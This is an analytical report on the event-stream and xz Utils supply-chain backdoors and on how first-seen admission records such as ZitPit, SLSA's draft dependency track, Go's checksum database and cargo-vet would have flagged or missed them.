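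Removing the bad versions was awkward because package managers do not normally replace a higher version number with a lower one. Debian therefore published its old 5.4.5 code under a version number that began with 5.6.1, and openSUSE did something similar. Meissner advised people whose Tumbleweed machines accepted SSH connections from the internet to reinstall from scratch. Nobody knew whether the attacker had used the backdoor, and searching a machine probably would not have revealed a break-in.

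### Macs, containers and build servers

The compromised versions also reached programmers through tools unrelated to running servers. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists two package managers among the distributors: Homebrew, a popular way to install developer tools on a Mac, and pkgsrc. On the day of the disclosure, Pasechnik (2024) reported in *xz/liblzma has been compromised* that Homebrew's upgrade command was moving users from 5.6.1 back to 5.4.6. He added that Conda, a package manager common in scientific computing, also listed 5.6.1. Korinsky (2024), in *XZ Utils Compromised Releases*, quotes a colleague as saying that MacPorts, an alternative to Homebrew, had switched to 5.6.1 two days earlier.

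Many of these users did not install xz directly. The note-taking app Joplin warned people who compile it on a Mac that they might have the compromised version. Joplin's *Security* explains that the app's build instructions suggest an optional image library, which needs Python and other packages, which in turn need xz.

The xz Utils backdoor could not have worked on any of the Macs managed by MiWorkspace's Mac team. MiWorkspace's *XZ and You* explains that macOS has no systemd and lacks a basic Linux library that the backdoor required, and that the script injected the code only when building Linux packages. Although the files were inactive on these Macs, the team deleted the two affected versions from the usual Homebrew folders on every machine it managed. This was sensible because nobody had finished analysing the backdoor.

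CircleCI's *Investigation completed for CVE-2024-3094* reported that an initial investigation had found neither version in the ready-made images the CI service offers customers. An image is a stored copy of a small Linux system from which a CI host can start a fresh working environment, called a container. GitLab's *Important information regarding xz-utils CVE-2024-3094* (2024) likewise reported that its hosted services and the default packages for customers who run GitLab themselves were not affected.

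Some public CI images, however, did contain the backdoor, and still had it more than 16 months after the disclosure. In August 2025, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) identified 12 affected Debian images on Docker Hub, the largest public collection of container images. Other images built on top of these brought the total to more than 35. One was for building software with Jenkins, a widely used CI server, and anyone who downloaded its latest version still got the backdoor. Another was an older version of an image for running GitHub's CI jobs on one's own hardware.

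Unlike the Mac installations, these images contained Debian's own compiled library with the working backdoor inside. Binarly concedes that the practical danger was limited. An attacker would need the secret key, a network connection to the container, and an SSH server running in it, which few build containers have. According to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, Debian declined to remove its old images because they were outdated. Binarly only partly accepted this reasoning. The Jenkins image supports Binarly's objection, since the image's users were relying on an outdated copy of Debian they had not chosen.

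The figure of 35 is a minimum because Binarly searched only a hand-picked list of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. It looked for images based on Debian and did not check those based on Fedora or openSUSE.

The distributions also worried that an intruder might have tampered with other software compiled on build servers that had the backdoored library installed. Debian halted its builds on 30 March and reinstalled the build machines from its stable release. Canonical's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed* (2024) announced that the company would discard every package compiled for Ubuntu 24.04 since 26 February and rebuild them all on new machines, which delayed the beta release by a week. Canonical did this as a precaution, not because it had found a tampered package.

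### Why ordinary installs and tests looked normal

Nothing connects the two attackers, but both used the same kinds of delay, including waiting between preparation and attack. right9ctrl added flatmap-stream 26 days before the malicious release. The groundwork for the xz backdoor began eight months before the payload. In June 2023 the account called Hans Jansen submitted a change to how the library chooses between faster and slower routines at startup, a mechanism the backdoor later used to gain control. In July Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz to switch that feature off in its tests of xz, saying it clashed with one of the testing tools. Either change could have been innocent on its own. According to Lins and colleagues, an automated check identified Tan as an official contact for xz and labelled the request ready to merge.

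Both attacks also took effect only in certain builds. People usually try out a new dependency by installing it, running their tests and perhaps making a test build. Copay could have done all of that with flatmap-stream 0.1.1 without triggering the second stage, which ran only in a release build. Similarly, an engineer who compiled the compromised xz by hand would have tested a library without the backdoor.

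These build conditions also meant that neither attacker had to upload the compromised app or library. Copay's own release process put the key-stealing code into the wallet app, and the distributions' servers compiled the backdoor into the library. Users then received both through the normal channels from organisations they already trusted.

The final conditions were checked while the program was running. The flatmap-stream code stole private keys only from wallets that held enough money, and the xz backdoor left SSH login checks working correctly until the holder of the right key connected. Every such condition reduced the number of potential victims. The xz backdoor did not work on Arch, and the flatmap-stream code did nothing to almost everyone who downloaded it. But the conditions also meant that the people most likely to look closely, such as testers and security researchers, were unlikely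 to see anything happen.

Neither backdoor was perfectly hidden. The flatmap-stream loader used an outdated encryption function, so some developers saw a warning about that function. Gentoo reported crashes with xz 5.6.0 on the day of its release, and from 4 March testers at Red Hat's distributions saw memory errors in the part of the library where the backdoor started.

These looked like ordinary bugs, and some were. The Gentoo crashes seem to have come from a real fault in the feature Hans Jansen had introduced, and Tan fixed it on 5 March. The memory errors came from the backdoor. On 8 March Tan published a supposed fix for them, which *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls an effective misdirection. Tan actually fixed them a day later by replacing the two test files that held the payload. Tan said that the original files had used random data from Tan's own machine and that the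 new ones would be easier for others to reproduce.

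## What a first-seen admission record stores and decides

Nobody at Copay had to approve flatmap-stream 0.1.1 before npm installed it. *ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that requires approval before outside code can run. The system is designed for machines on which AI coding agents install software.

A first-seen admission system records that a file has arrived, holds it, and relies on a person or a rule to decide correctly whether to admit it. One product may do all three and store the results in a single entry, which makes the functions easy to confuse, but each can fail separately. For example, the system may accurately record malware without stopping anyone from installing it, or block a file until review and still reach the wrong decision.

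### How ZitPit defines an arrival

Taylor and colleagues, of the VEOX Research Group, worry about how quickly agents act. An agent asked to set up a project may copy the repository, read its configuration files, install dependencies and run build scripts before anyone reviews anything. Other tools cover parts of this process. Provenance systems supply signed evidence of where and how someone built an artifact, package firewalls screen downloads, and runtime monitors watch code after it starts. ZitPit, an open-source program written in Rust, would add a decision about whether a specific artifact may run on a particular machine.

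In ZitPit, artifacts include package archives, particular versions of Git repositories, downloaded installers, reusable steps in CI workflows, and settings files that can make an editor or an agent run something as soon as someone opens a project. A protected host is a developer's machine or CI host on which ZitPit controls what may run. A policy event is the lasting record ZitPit creates when it identifies the artifact a request refers to, evaluates it, and grants or denies permission.

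An artifact is first-seen if the machines under one ZitPit installation have not yet encountered its "immutable identity", an identifier that cannot later point to different contents, such as a digest or a full Git commit ID. Because ZitPit checks this identity rather than the package's name, a new release of a library the organisation has used for ten years counts as first-seen. So does a release that millions of other people have installed, if it is new to that installation. A first install of the median npm project that He and colleagues studied, including its development tools, would create more than 800 first-seen events.

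Each event has seven fields. The selector is what the person or agent asked for, which may be as loose as a package name or a repository branch. The resolved immutable identity is the exact artifact that request led to. ZitPit keeps both because the same request, such as an npm version range, can lead to different artifacts on different days. The provenance result records whether the evidence of the artifact's origin passed verification, and the verdict records what the artifact may now do. The evidence pointer links to the reports behind the verdict. The context field describes the circumstances of the request, and the expiry and revocation field records when the approval lapses and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

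The last field matters because an approval reflects only what the organisation knew at the time. If a package turns out to be malicious a month later, staff can look up its digest, withdraw the approval and trace where it went. Taylor and colleagues call the event a "missing join key" for this kind of recall. How well the recall would work depends on how much detail the context holds. In their example the context gives only the kind of machine, a protected host, so an investigator could not tell from it which of several hundred laptops to examine.

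### Seven verdicts instead of yes or no

Taylor and colleagues propose seven verdicts. They argue that a choice between allowing and blocking is too coarse, because downloading a file is much less dangerous than running it.

| Verdict | What the artifact may do |
|---|---|
| FETCH_ONLY | Arrive on disk, but not run on a protected host |
| UNPACK_ONLY | Have its archive opened for inspection, but not run |
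| BUILD_NO_NETWORK | Build in a controlled environment without general network access |
| TEST_NO_SECRETS | Run tests in an isolated environment that holds no passwords or keys |
| RUN_DEV | Run on a protected host while the approval is still fresh |
| RUN_CI | Run on a CI host, under stricter identity requirements |
| BLOCKED | Nothing, because it is malicious, unsupported or out of date |

A new dependency typically gets the verdict FETCH_ONLY. The verdicts between FETCH_ONLY and RUN_DEV let an organisation learn more about an artifact at limited risk. For instance, a package that tries to steal passwords during installation would find none in the test environment and could not send any out of the build environment.

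The verdicts cover only what code may do on the organisation's own machines, not what it may do after it ships to customers inside a product, which is where the code hidden in flatmap-stream stole private keys. ZitPit's design does include an optional later stage that inspects outgoing releases. Taylor and colleagues also say little about what should move an artifact from one verdict to the next. They define the verdicts and leave the organisation to write the policy for using them.

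### What the published timings measure

The evidence on how ZitPit handles arriving artifacts is about speed. Taylor and colleagues timed requests for five public Git repositories (Git, Go, Python, Node.js and Terraform), making five requests per repository in each of three modes. Direct requests to the original server had medians of 433 to 1,062 milliseconds, depending on the repository. The medians were 32 to 44 milliseconds when ZitPit answered from an approved copy on disk, and 13 to 16 milliseconds when it answered from a copy in memory.

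These requests listed a repository's branches and versions without downloading its code. The faster modes applied only to artifacts that ZitPit had already approved. The timings therefore leave out the delay that matters most for a first-seen artifact, which is the time needed to examine it and reach a verdict. The test included no malicious packages, so it cannot show whether ZitPit would catch one. Taylor and colleagues mention public collections of malicious packages as possible benchmark material but report no detection rate.

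The paper describes the result as deliberately modest and gives a sensible reason for measuring speed: people tend to bypass security controls that slow them down. If an approved package arrives faster than an unapproved one, developers have a reason to stay with the system. Whether they would also put up with the wait for first approvals is a separate question about operating cost.

ZitPit's coverage was also narrow in April 2026. Git requests were the only route for outside code listed as implemented. Coverage of Rust build scripts and GitHub's CI workflows was partial, and coverage of npm, Python's PyPI registry and downloaded installers was only planned. Linux distribution packages did not appear in the coverage tables. That version would not have intercepted event-stream or xz on the routes by which they reached most users.

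More coverage would not fully solve the problem, because ZitPit can only hold what passes through it. Taylor and colleagues call this the hardest part of the design. They ask for unsupported routes to be openly labeled as unsupported, so that users don't assume the system protects them.

### SLSA's draft statement for each dependency

The *Dependency Track* of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines an arrival record more formally. SLSA is an open specification that mainly covers evidence of how software was built. Most open-source projects do not publish such evidence, so users cannot check it for every dependency. The new track therefore describes what the receiving organisation can record for itself.

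The track is not yet part of the standard. When SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification in November 2025, it said that work on the track would continue. As of December 2026, the track is still a working draft that its editors may change or discard. A formal proposal for it is open for community review, according to SLSA's *Current activities*.

Under the draft, an organisation brings in outside files through a platform, usually a package store with scanners and digest checks. The platform issues one statement for every artifact it admits. The statement identifies the organisation and the platform, and records the artifact's source registry, name, version, digest and arrival time. From level 2 upwards, the statement for a transitive dependency also gives the digest of the parent package that pulled it in. An investigator could then work out why a package that nobody chose is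 on a build server.

The draft has three levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 1, Inventoried | Issue a statement for every direct and transitive build dependency; the statement may be unsigned |
| 2, Controlled | Serve as the configured route for all these dependencies; check each digest, and the publisher's signature if there is one; record every admission policy it applies; sign the statement |
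| 3, Screened | Block all other routes; record whether upstream evidence exists and passed verification; protect the signing key and each dependency's intake from hostile code; log its signatures publicly |

The level 3 protections are a response to Shai Hulud, a series of npm worms whose install scripts stole passwords and keys. If a malicious package could reach the platform's signing key, it could forge a clean statement about itself or later packages. The draft therefore requires the platform to sign statements in an environment where no dependency code has run.

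The name of level 3, "Screened", is misleading. A summary table in the draft still lists a malware feed, a list of forbidden packages and a minimum release age as level 3 requirements, but the detailed requirements contain none of these, and SLSA leaves the choice of scans and policies to each organisation. A platform that applies no admission policies records an empty list, so it could reach level 3 without running any malware scans. It could also admit an artifact whose upstream build evidence had failed verification, as long as the statement recorded the failure. Anyone who relies on the statement may reject it for either reason, but the level alone gives them no reason to.

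SLSA states that its levels grade how far others can trust the statement, not whether they can trust the dependency. A verified record of how someone built a package does not show that they meant well. The draft calls publisher signatures the strongest control against the takeover of a publisher's account. That holds against a thief without the signing key, but not against a newcomer like right9ctrl or Tan.

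ZitPit records refusals as well as approvals, and it has a field for expiry and revocation. SLSA requires statements only for the artifacts that a platform admits, and the statements have no expiry date, but they do have dedicated fields for the parent dependency, the time of arrival and each policy applied. SLSA also covers a smaller range of artifacts than ZitPit, since its current draft applies to dependencies used in a build and leaves runtime dependencies, container base images and developer tools for later.

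### A record for one harmless package

SLSA's description of the format uses version 4.17.21 of Lodash, a popular JavaScript library of small utility functions, as its example. The table below combines that example with ZitPit's fields. The package, time, digest and signature result come from SLSA, though the digest is only a placeholder. The other entries are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry | Format that includes it |
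|---|---|---|
| Request | lodash, any compatible 4.x release | ZitPit |
| Exact artifact | lodash 4.17.21, digest beginning abc123 | Both |
| Source | npm's public registry | SLSA |
| Arrival | 15 June 2026, 14:23 UTC, through the organisation's package store | SLSA |
| Parent dependency | None; the project asks for lodash directly | SLSA |
| Integrity | The digest matches the expected value | SLSA |
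| Publisher signature | Verified as the lodash maintainer's | SLSA |
| Policy results | Known-malware list, version 12: allow | SLSA |
| Verdict | RUN_DEV | ZitPit |
| Evidence | Link to the stored test report | ZitPit |
| Context | Install by a coding agent on a developer's laptop | ZitPit |
| Expiry and revocation | Approval lapses after 90 days; nobody has withdrawn it | ZitPit |

Most of these entries are facts that software can collect and check without judgment, such as whether the digest matches. The policy result is also automatic, and it shows only that lodash was missing from one list on one day. The verdict is the organisation's judgment that these facts are enough to let the code run. A malicious package that nobody had reported yet could have produced the same table.

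### Go's checksum database keeps a record for everyone

Since 2019, the central database of digests that Cox described has given Go programmers a shared record of the digest each module version had when it was first seen. Each Go project already kept the digests of its dependencies in a local file, go.sum. Hockman (2019), in *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched*, explained that when a project downloaded a version for the first time, it had nothing to compare the digest with, so a dishonest server could have given one developer different code from everyone else.

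When go.sum has no entry for a version, the go command looks for one in the checksum database and stops if the digests differ or the database cannot supply an entry. A version is "first seen" by Go's database when anyone in the world first requests it, and by ZitPit when one organisation first does.

The entries are stored in a transparent log, which allows additions but exposes any deletion or change. The go command checks that each entry it receives is in the log and that the log still contains everything it held before. Outside auditors can check the log too. Neither Google, which runs the database, nor a package's author could rewrite an old entry without being detected.

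Cox and Valsorda's *Proposal* (2019) says the database guarantees a correct download, which it defines as "the same code everyone else downloads". It adds that developers should vet their dependencies much more than they do, but that vetting is worthless if tomorrow's download can differ from the one they vetted.

A uniform record like this can expose a substitution. Google's *Supply chain security for Go, Part 2* (2023) gives the example of a December 2022 compromise that affected PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's test releases needed the torchtriton package, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. An attacker registered the unused name on PyPI, and Python's installer installed the attacker's version. Google argues that a database like Go's would have shown that the digest of the attacker's version did not match the earlier one.

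A first-seen record doesn't help when the code it first records is already malicious. In February 2025, Boychenko reported in *Go Supply Chain Attack* that a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a popular Go database module, had gone undetected for years. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) lists every version of the imitation as affected. The attacker had published the malicious code and then replaced it on GitHub with harmless code. Go users who installed the module kept receiving the malicious version, whose digest matched Go's checksum database every time, while people who looked at GitHub saw nothing wrong.

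Boychenko describes this as an abuse of the way Go's servers store copies. In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Filippo Valsorda, a Go maintainer who helped design the database, argues instead that the weak point was GitHub's website, which does not check that the code it displays is the code Go users install. He has the better argument about the mechanism, since the database did what its designers had promised. But Go let people install the module without anyone having judged whether it was safe.

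### cargo-vet holds a change until someone has read the code

Rust programmers can add that judgment with Mozilla's cargo-vet tool. Mozilla's *How it Works* describes a check that runs in continuous integration. When a proposed change adds or updates a Rust package, cargo-vet looks for an audit by the project itself or by an organisation whose audits the project accepts. If it finds none, it rejects the change. By default, the rule also covers transitive dependencies, according to Mozilla's *Specifying Policies*.

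This keeps unaudited code out of the shared project, but it takes effect later than ZitPit's hold would. A developer may have compiled and run the crate on their own machine before proposing the change.

Mozilla's *Recording Audits* describes short entries that each give the auditor's name, the standard the crate met and the version the auditor read. An entry can also cover just the differences between two versions, so the next auditor doesn't have to read the whole crate again. A third type records that a crate failed. Projects keep old entries even after they stop using a crate, because other projects may need them.

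Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two standards. "Safe-to-run" means that people can compile, run and test a crate on a workstation or CI host without unpleasant surprises, such as the crate reading unrelated files or contacting untrusted servers. "Safe-to-deploy" adds that the crate will not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software. "Safe-to-run" resembles ZitPit's RUN_DEV and RUN_CI verdicts, but ZitPit has no equivalent of "safe-to-deploy", because that standard concerns the product that reaches users.

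Neither standard requires the auditor to follow every line of logic. For "safe-to-deploy", auditors focus on code that switches off Rust's memory protections and on powerful operations such as file access. Mozilla's *Performing Audits* warns that the public repository may not match the archive users will download, so auditors read the archive.

Human audits take a lot of work, so cargo-vet allows several exceptions. When a project adopts the tool, all its existing dependencies are exempted without an audit. A malicious crate already among them would stay. If an auditor later records that the crate failed an audit, that record overrides the exemption, according to the documentation of Fuchsia, a Google operating system. Mozilla's *First-Party Code* explains that cargo-vet enforces audits only for crates from crates.io, Rust's main public registry. The tool treats crates taken directly from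 a Git repository or a private registry as trusted, so they generally need no audit.

A project can also trust a publisher in advance. In the audit file that Mozilla keeps for Firefox, the developer Paul Adenot vouches for his own releases of an audio crate from 9 May 2019 to 1 February 2026. During that period, Firefox can accept a new release without anyone reading it first. The entry covers only releases from Adenot's account, so a release from a new maintainer's account would need a separate approval. Of all the entries in these systems, this one comes closest to recording who holds publishing rights.

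### What makes a decision correct

cargo-vet's audits record only that a named person approved some code under a stated standard. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) sets similar limits on other evidence, such as matching digests. A matching digest shows that a file is the one somebody recorded earlier, but not what the author intended or whether the code is correct. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) applies the same reasoning to registries such as npm. It recommends that organisations fetch packages through a proxy they control, but avoids calling the admitted packages trusted.

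Taylor and colleagues do not claim that ZitPit can prove unknown software harmless, and they concede that trusted publishers can still ship bad code. ZitPit's Mirage Lab component gathers evidence by observing how an artifact behaves when it runs. Taylor and colleagues warn that Mirage Lab can miss code that waits, recognises a test environment, or acts only in a particular setting, a description that closely fits the event-stream and xz code.

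The value of a hold depends on what happens during it. If a policy approves every artifact with a matching digest and a valid publisher signature, the hold lasts a fraction of a second and leaves a complete record, but the gate admits anything an authorised publisher releases. A policy that keeps every artifact at FETCH_ONLY until a person has read it would at least prevent unread code from running. That person would have hundreds of packages to read and could still overlook the harmful part.

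When a gate admits something harmful, the organisation will want to know whether the gate broke its own rule or followed a poor one. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping the rule that was in force at the time, so that later policy changes do not confuse the review. SLSA's draft requires the name and version of every policy a platform applies. ZitPit's seven fields include no separate field for either, so an investigator could find them only if the linked evidence included them.

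## What the record would have shown in each case

No published account describes a first-seen admission system facing either attack, but the release dates are public, so we can reconstruct what such a system would have recorded.

Suppose an organisation logs every outside file as it arrives and flags the new ones. Which files count as new depends on how the log identifies them. A log keyed by package name flags only packages the organisation has never used. A log keyed by version flags every new release, and one keyed by digest flags every file whose bytes differ from those already logged. A log keyed by publisher flags a package when it comes from an account or signing key that has not supplied it before.

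The table shows each key applied to four recipients. Two are teams that use event-stream and differ only in when they first installed version 3.3.6. The others are a Linux distribution that packages xz from the upstream tarball and an ordinary machine that installs the distribution's package. The entries are reconstructed from the dates given by Snyk and *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, on the assumption that the system misses no arrivals and that one account published every version of flatmap-stream.

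| Key | Team that first installed event-stream 3.3.6 in mid-September 2018 | Team that first installed it in mid-October 2018 | Distribution that packages xz | Machine that installs the distribution's xz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Flag on clean flatmap-stream 0.1.0, none on malicious 0.1.1 | Flag on 0.1.1 | No flag | No flag |
| Version | Flags on 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 | Flag on 0.1.1 | Flags on 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Flag on every packaged version |
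| Digest | Flags on 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 | Flag on 0.1.1 | Flags on 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Flag on every packaged build |
| Publisher | Flags on event-stream's new publisher and on 0.1.0, none on 0.1.1 | Flags on event-stream's new publisher and on 0.1.1, in the same install | Flag on clean 5.4.2 in March 2023, none on 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 | No flag |

### The same package in September and October

The September team received flatmap-stream 0.1.0, a package it had never seen, so the record would have flagged it under every key. A reviewer would rightly have approved it.

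With a record keyed by name, that approval would have covered every later version. The team's next fresh install after 5 October would have brought in 0.1.1 without requiring anyone to review it. A record keyed by version or digest would have flagged the package again, and the gate could then have held 0.1.1. The hold would have helped only if a reviewer or a rule had found a reason to refuse that version.

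This second flag would have appeared only on flatmap-stream. Event-stream 3.3.6 had not changed, so a team that logged only the packages listed in its own package.json would have seen nothing new in October, even if it also logged their digests.

The record would have flagged the malicious file for the October team under all four keys. Oddly, this means a name-keyed record works better for a team that adopts the package late than for one that adopted it early and reviewed it properly. But the late team would have had no approved copy of flatmap-stream to compare with the new one. If it was setting up a new project, it would also have had hundreds of other flags to deal with that day.

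A third team, with a lockfile from September, would have had no flag in October because nothing new arrived. That would have been the correct result, as long as the team's install command obeyed the lockfile. Status, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, used the npm command that overrides the lockfile, as one of its developers pointed out in *Wallet dependency compromised*. Status was not using event-stream at the time, so the mistake did no harm.

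It is unclear which of these teams Copay most resembled, because neither npm nor Snyk says when Copay's developers first installed flatmap-stream. If they had already installed 0.1.0 in September, a record keyed by package name would have failed at the one company the attacker was targeting.

### xz 5.6.0 as a routine update

Linux distributions had shipped xz for years before Jia Tan sent a first patch, so a record keyed by package name would have raised no alert at any point in the attack. Debian already has a review step with the same limitation. Its archive team manually examines any source package that is not yet in the archive, and any existing one that starts to produce a binary package under a new name. Ordinary updates skip this queue, which Debian calls NEW. Version 5.6.0 of xz used the existing package names, so it did not go through that review.

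Flatmap-stream would have entered the queue if anyone had packaged it for Debian. But the reviewers concentrate on licences and packaging, and they would have seen whichever version the packager submitted.

A version or digest record would have raised flags for xz, but each one would have looked like a normal update. On a machine that followed Debian unstable closely, it would have flagged 5.6.0-0.1 on 26 February 2024, a revised package on 28 February, 5.6.1 on 27 March, and the package that removed the backdoor on 28 March. A gate that automatically held every new file for a week would also have delayed the repair by a week. Because the repaired package's version number also began with 5.6.1, a careless search for bad versions would have matched it.

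Versions and digests give the same result in the table because both attackers published their code under new version numbers. The results can differ in other cases. A digest record would distinguish the two archives of xz 5.6.0 on GitHub, only one of which contained the malicious build script, but a version record would not.

Digests can also be too strict. On Openwall's list, Alexander Patrakov compared two Arch Linux packages of xz 5.6.1, one supposedly vulnerable and the other supposedly fixed. The library files differed, but when he disassembled them, the instructions were the same. He concluded that neither contained the backdoor. A digest record would have flagged the second package as new, although its code did the same thing as the first one's.

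For an ordinary machine, the publisher column is the least useful. The machine gets xz from Debian or Fedora, as it did before Tan joined the project, so the recorded publisher never changes. Freund wrote in his disclosure on Openwall's list that he first thought Debian's package had been compromised, then traced the problem upstream. A record on his machine could have pointed to Tan only if Debian had passed on the identity of whoever signed the original tarball.

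Repackaging hid flatmap-stream in a similar way. *Event-Stream Package Security Update* (Maetzel, 2018) lists 36 extensions for the Visual Studio Code editor that contained the malicious code. Anyone who installed one received a finished extension under the extension author's name. A first-seen record on their laptop would have listed the extension, but it would not have listed flatmap-stream unless the system had opened the package and recorded its contents.

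### A new publisher on a clean release

The publisher key would have given the earliest warning. right9ctrl's first release of event-stream, 3.3.5, came out 30 days before the malicious flatmap-stream. Tan's first release of xz, 5.4.2, came out 343 days before 5.6.0. Both first releases were clean, so a reviewer who read the flagged code would have found nothing wrong.

Checking whether the new publisher had permission would not have helped either, because both right9ctrl and Tan had it. In the GitHub discussion of the attack (2018), one user posted npm's public list of event-stream's owners, which contained only right9ctrl. A reviewer who checked would have approved both publishers, and the record would then have listed them as known.

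The lead times are also maximums. Version 3.3.5 was the newest event-stream for only four days. A team that made no fresh install in those days would have first seen right9ctrl's name in version 3.3.6, together with flatmap-stream. If its next install came in mid-October, it would have received the warning about the publisher at the same time as the attack.

An organisation could instead use the flag to treat every release from a new publisher as suspect for a set period. With xz, a six-month probation would have ended in September 2023, well before the attack. A full year would have covered both malicious releases, ending nine days after 5.6.1. For event-stream, even a short probation would have covered the dates of the attack, but right9ctrl published nothing harmful in event-stream itself. The probation would have had to extend to any dependency the new publisher added, including later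 releases of it from another account.

Under SLSA's draft format for intake statements, a platform at level 2 or above must refuse an artifact whose publisher signature fails verification. A platform configured to accept only Collin's key would have refused xz 5.4.2 until someone decided to accept Tan's. But if a publisher does not sign releases, the platform records "unavailable" and may still admit the package, so the rule would rarely detect a handover on a registry where few publishers sign.

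### How many flags an ordinary project would raise

A flag is only useful if someone has time to deal with it. Arvanitis and colleagues write that manual vetting proved inadequate for the number of dependencies in modern applications. The median npm project that He and colleagues studied has roughly 870 dependencies, so its first install would raise about that many flags under any key except publisher. The number of publisher flags would depend on how the system treats accounts that supply several packages.

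The number of later flags depends on how often packages change. npm has 25 million releases of 3 million packages, or roughly eight per package over its lifetime. If that means one or two releases per package per year, a project that took every update would get about 870 to 1,740 version flags a year, or three to seven each working day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person four to seven weeks a year.

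This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. npm's average includes many abandoned packages, and the packages that popular projects use probably change more often. But a team that updates once a month skips any release that is replaced before its next update, and projects in the same organisation share many dependencies.

Flags would also arrive in large batches, sometimes when a fix was urgent. GitHub's *fix(package): avoid depending on flatmap-stream* (2018) records how one project responded to the attack the day after npm removed the package. The project updated two development tools by changing two lines in package.json, and the lockfile gained 1,416 lines and lost 1,108. Each package takes up several lines, so the change probably introduced a hundred or more new artifacts to remove one bad one. A reviewer following the rules would have had to examine all of them before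 the fix could be merged.

The volume in a whole Linux distribution is much greater. In Ubuntu's *What's happening in Noble repositories?*, a member of the release channel counted 7,207 packages whose current files for Intel and AMD processors dated from after the compromised xz arrived. That is more than 200 packages a day over about five weeks. A large concurrent project to change how Linux stores dates inflated the number. Even so, reviewers could very easily have approved two releases of a compression library without examining them closely.

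Publisher changes are almost certainly much rarer, though none of these counts measures them. If 2% of packages gained a new publisher in a year, the median project would see about 17 such flags, few enough for a team to investigate properly. Tarr described sharing publishing rights as common practice on npm, so most of those changes would be innocent, but the ones at event-stream and xz Utils would have looked innocent too.

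### Finding the projects that had installed flatmap-stream

Once someone identifies a malicious file, a first-seen record can show which machines received it, if each entry names the machine and the system logs later arrivals as well as the first.

Without such a record, people found out haphazardly. Developers of Apache Zeppelin, a data-analysis notebook project, learned that it depended on flatmap-stream 0.1.1 when npm removed the package and the build broke. In the GitHub discussion, developers told one another to list their projects' installed packages and look for that version.

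That check showed only what was installed at the time. FallingSnow, the user who opened the discussion, noted that flatmap-stream had three versions and that the latest, 0.1.2, removed the injected code. Neither Snyk's timeline nor npm's account mentions 0.1.2, so its release date is uncertain. A project could have run 0.1.1 in October, moved to 0.1.2 later, and looked clean by the time anyone checked. Without a lasting record of the versions installed, its developers would have had no reason to suspect that their build machine had run 0.1.1.

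Jayden Seric, whose 29 October report of an odd warning led to the discovery, described a similar problem on GitHub (2018). npm had deleted the malicious releases, so he published his own copies for researchers. He added that others could probably find the files in any project they had installed in the past month or so and not yet updated. Routine updates were therefore destroying the best evidence.

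Old lockfiles preserve part of this history, but they can mislead. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, lists public projects whose lockfiles pin flatmap-stream at 0.1.0 or 0.1.2. It also lists one at 0.1.1, in a copy of the update tool Dependabot. That lockfile is sample data for the tool's tests, so a text search for that version would report an infection where the package was probably never installed.

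Companies that ran a central package store or marketplace could do better. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and packages, blocked event-stream 3.3.6 and all three versions of flatmap-stream. Hodges (2018) wrote in *Blocking malicious event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* that Microsoft would also contact customers whose package feeds contained them. The block included flatmap-stream 0.1.0, which was clean, so an organisation that did the same would have had to withdraw an approval that had been correct in September.

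Microsoft scanned every extension in the Visual Studio Code marketplace and automatically uninstalled the affected ones from users' machines. According to Maetzel, four extensions were still blocked by June 2019. Two of them had not been on the original list of 36, so either the first scan missed them or they picked up the code afterwards.

### Cleaning up the machines that had run xz

The operators of a shared pool of machines for building and testing open-source software could identify which machines had used the compromised xz packages, as a first-seen record should allow. Jonglez (2024), in *CVE-2024-3094 (compromised xz-utils / liblzma)*, reported that only one machine had used them, and that the operators updated and restarted it on the day of the disclosure. Jonglez admitted that nobody yet seemed to know exactly what the malicious code did. Updating the package removes the backdoor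 but does not show whether anyone had used it.

Others could not be so selective, or chose not to be. Progress Linux (2024), a small distribution derived from Debian, audited its affected systems, code repositories and packages and found no signs of compromise. It still wiped its servers, created new signing keys on an offline machine, and began rebuilding its packages. Sourceware, which hosts the development of the GNU compiler and other basic tools, had an easier job. According to *Security warning about xz library compromise* (Wielaard, 2024), it reset three test containers, which ran on isolated machines and had no SSH installed. Because the containers were disposable, Sourceware did not need to know much about what had happened inside them.

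Build machines that produce software for other people present a harder problem, because investigators must identify which builds could have been altered as well as which hosts were infected. According to the Ubuntu discussion, searching for packages that depend on xz would have produced the wrong list. Those programs load the compression library when they run, so replacing the library was enough to fix them. But the compromised library had been present during every Ubuntu build for Intel or AMD processors since 26 February, and the tools that install packages during a build load it too. Any of those builds could in theory have been altered, whether or not the resulting program used xz.

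Ubuntu therefore selected packages by build date. Its developers copied older, good versions into the update channel one at a time, removed the suspect files, and only then started rebuilding. An admission record would have given the date the bad library reached each build machine. Ubuntu also needed a record of what each machine had built since then, which it had.

SLSA's draft allows this kind of link, since an inventory of a finished release can refer to the intake statements for its dependencies. The link would not have solved Ubuntu's problem, because in most of the 7,207 packages xz was part of the surrounding build system, not a dependency of the program, and the draft leaves such tools for later.

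Debian had the same difficulty, even with its stable release, which had never contained the backdoor. The machines that built security updates for stable also worked inside copies of the unstable distribution that may have included the vulnerable xz. Debian's Donald Norwood announced that the project would delay the next stable update, 12.6, while it investigated. In a developer thread, Bastian Blank complained that Debian let packages run with full administrative rights on its build hosts, and wrote that "we don't even know if the buildd hosts are untampered". PEB (2024), in *Re: xz backdoor*, replied for the system administrators that the situation was perhaps "not that good" and that they might need to change their priorities.

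Debian stopped its builds on 30 March to reinstall the build machines. That work was evidently unfinished on 31 March, when Debian's *Re: Archive back on* (2024) announced that the archive was processing packages again but still listed the build machines among the things to deal with.

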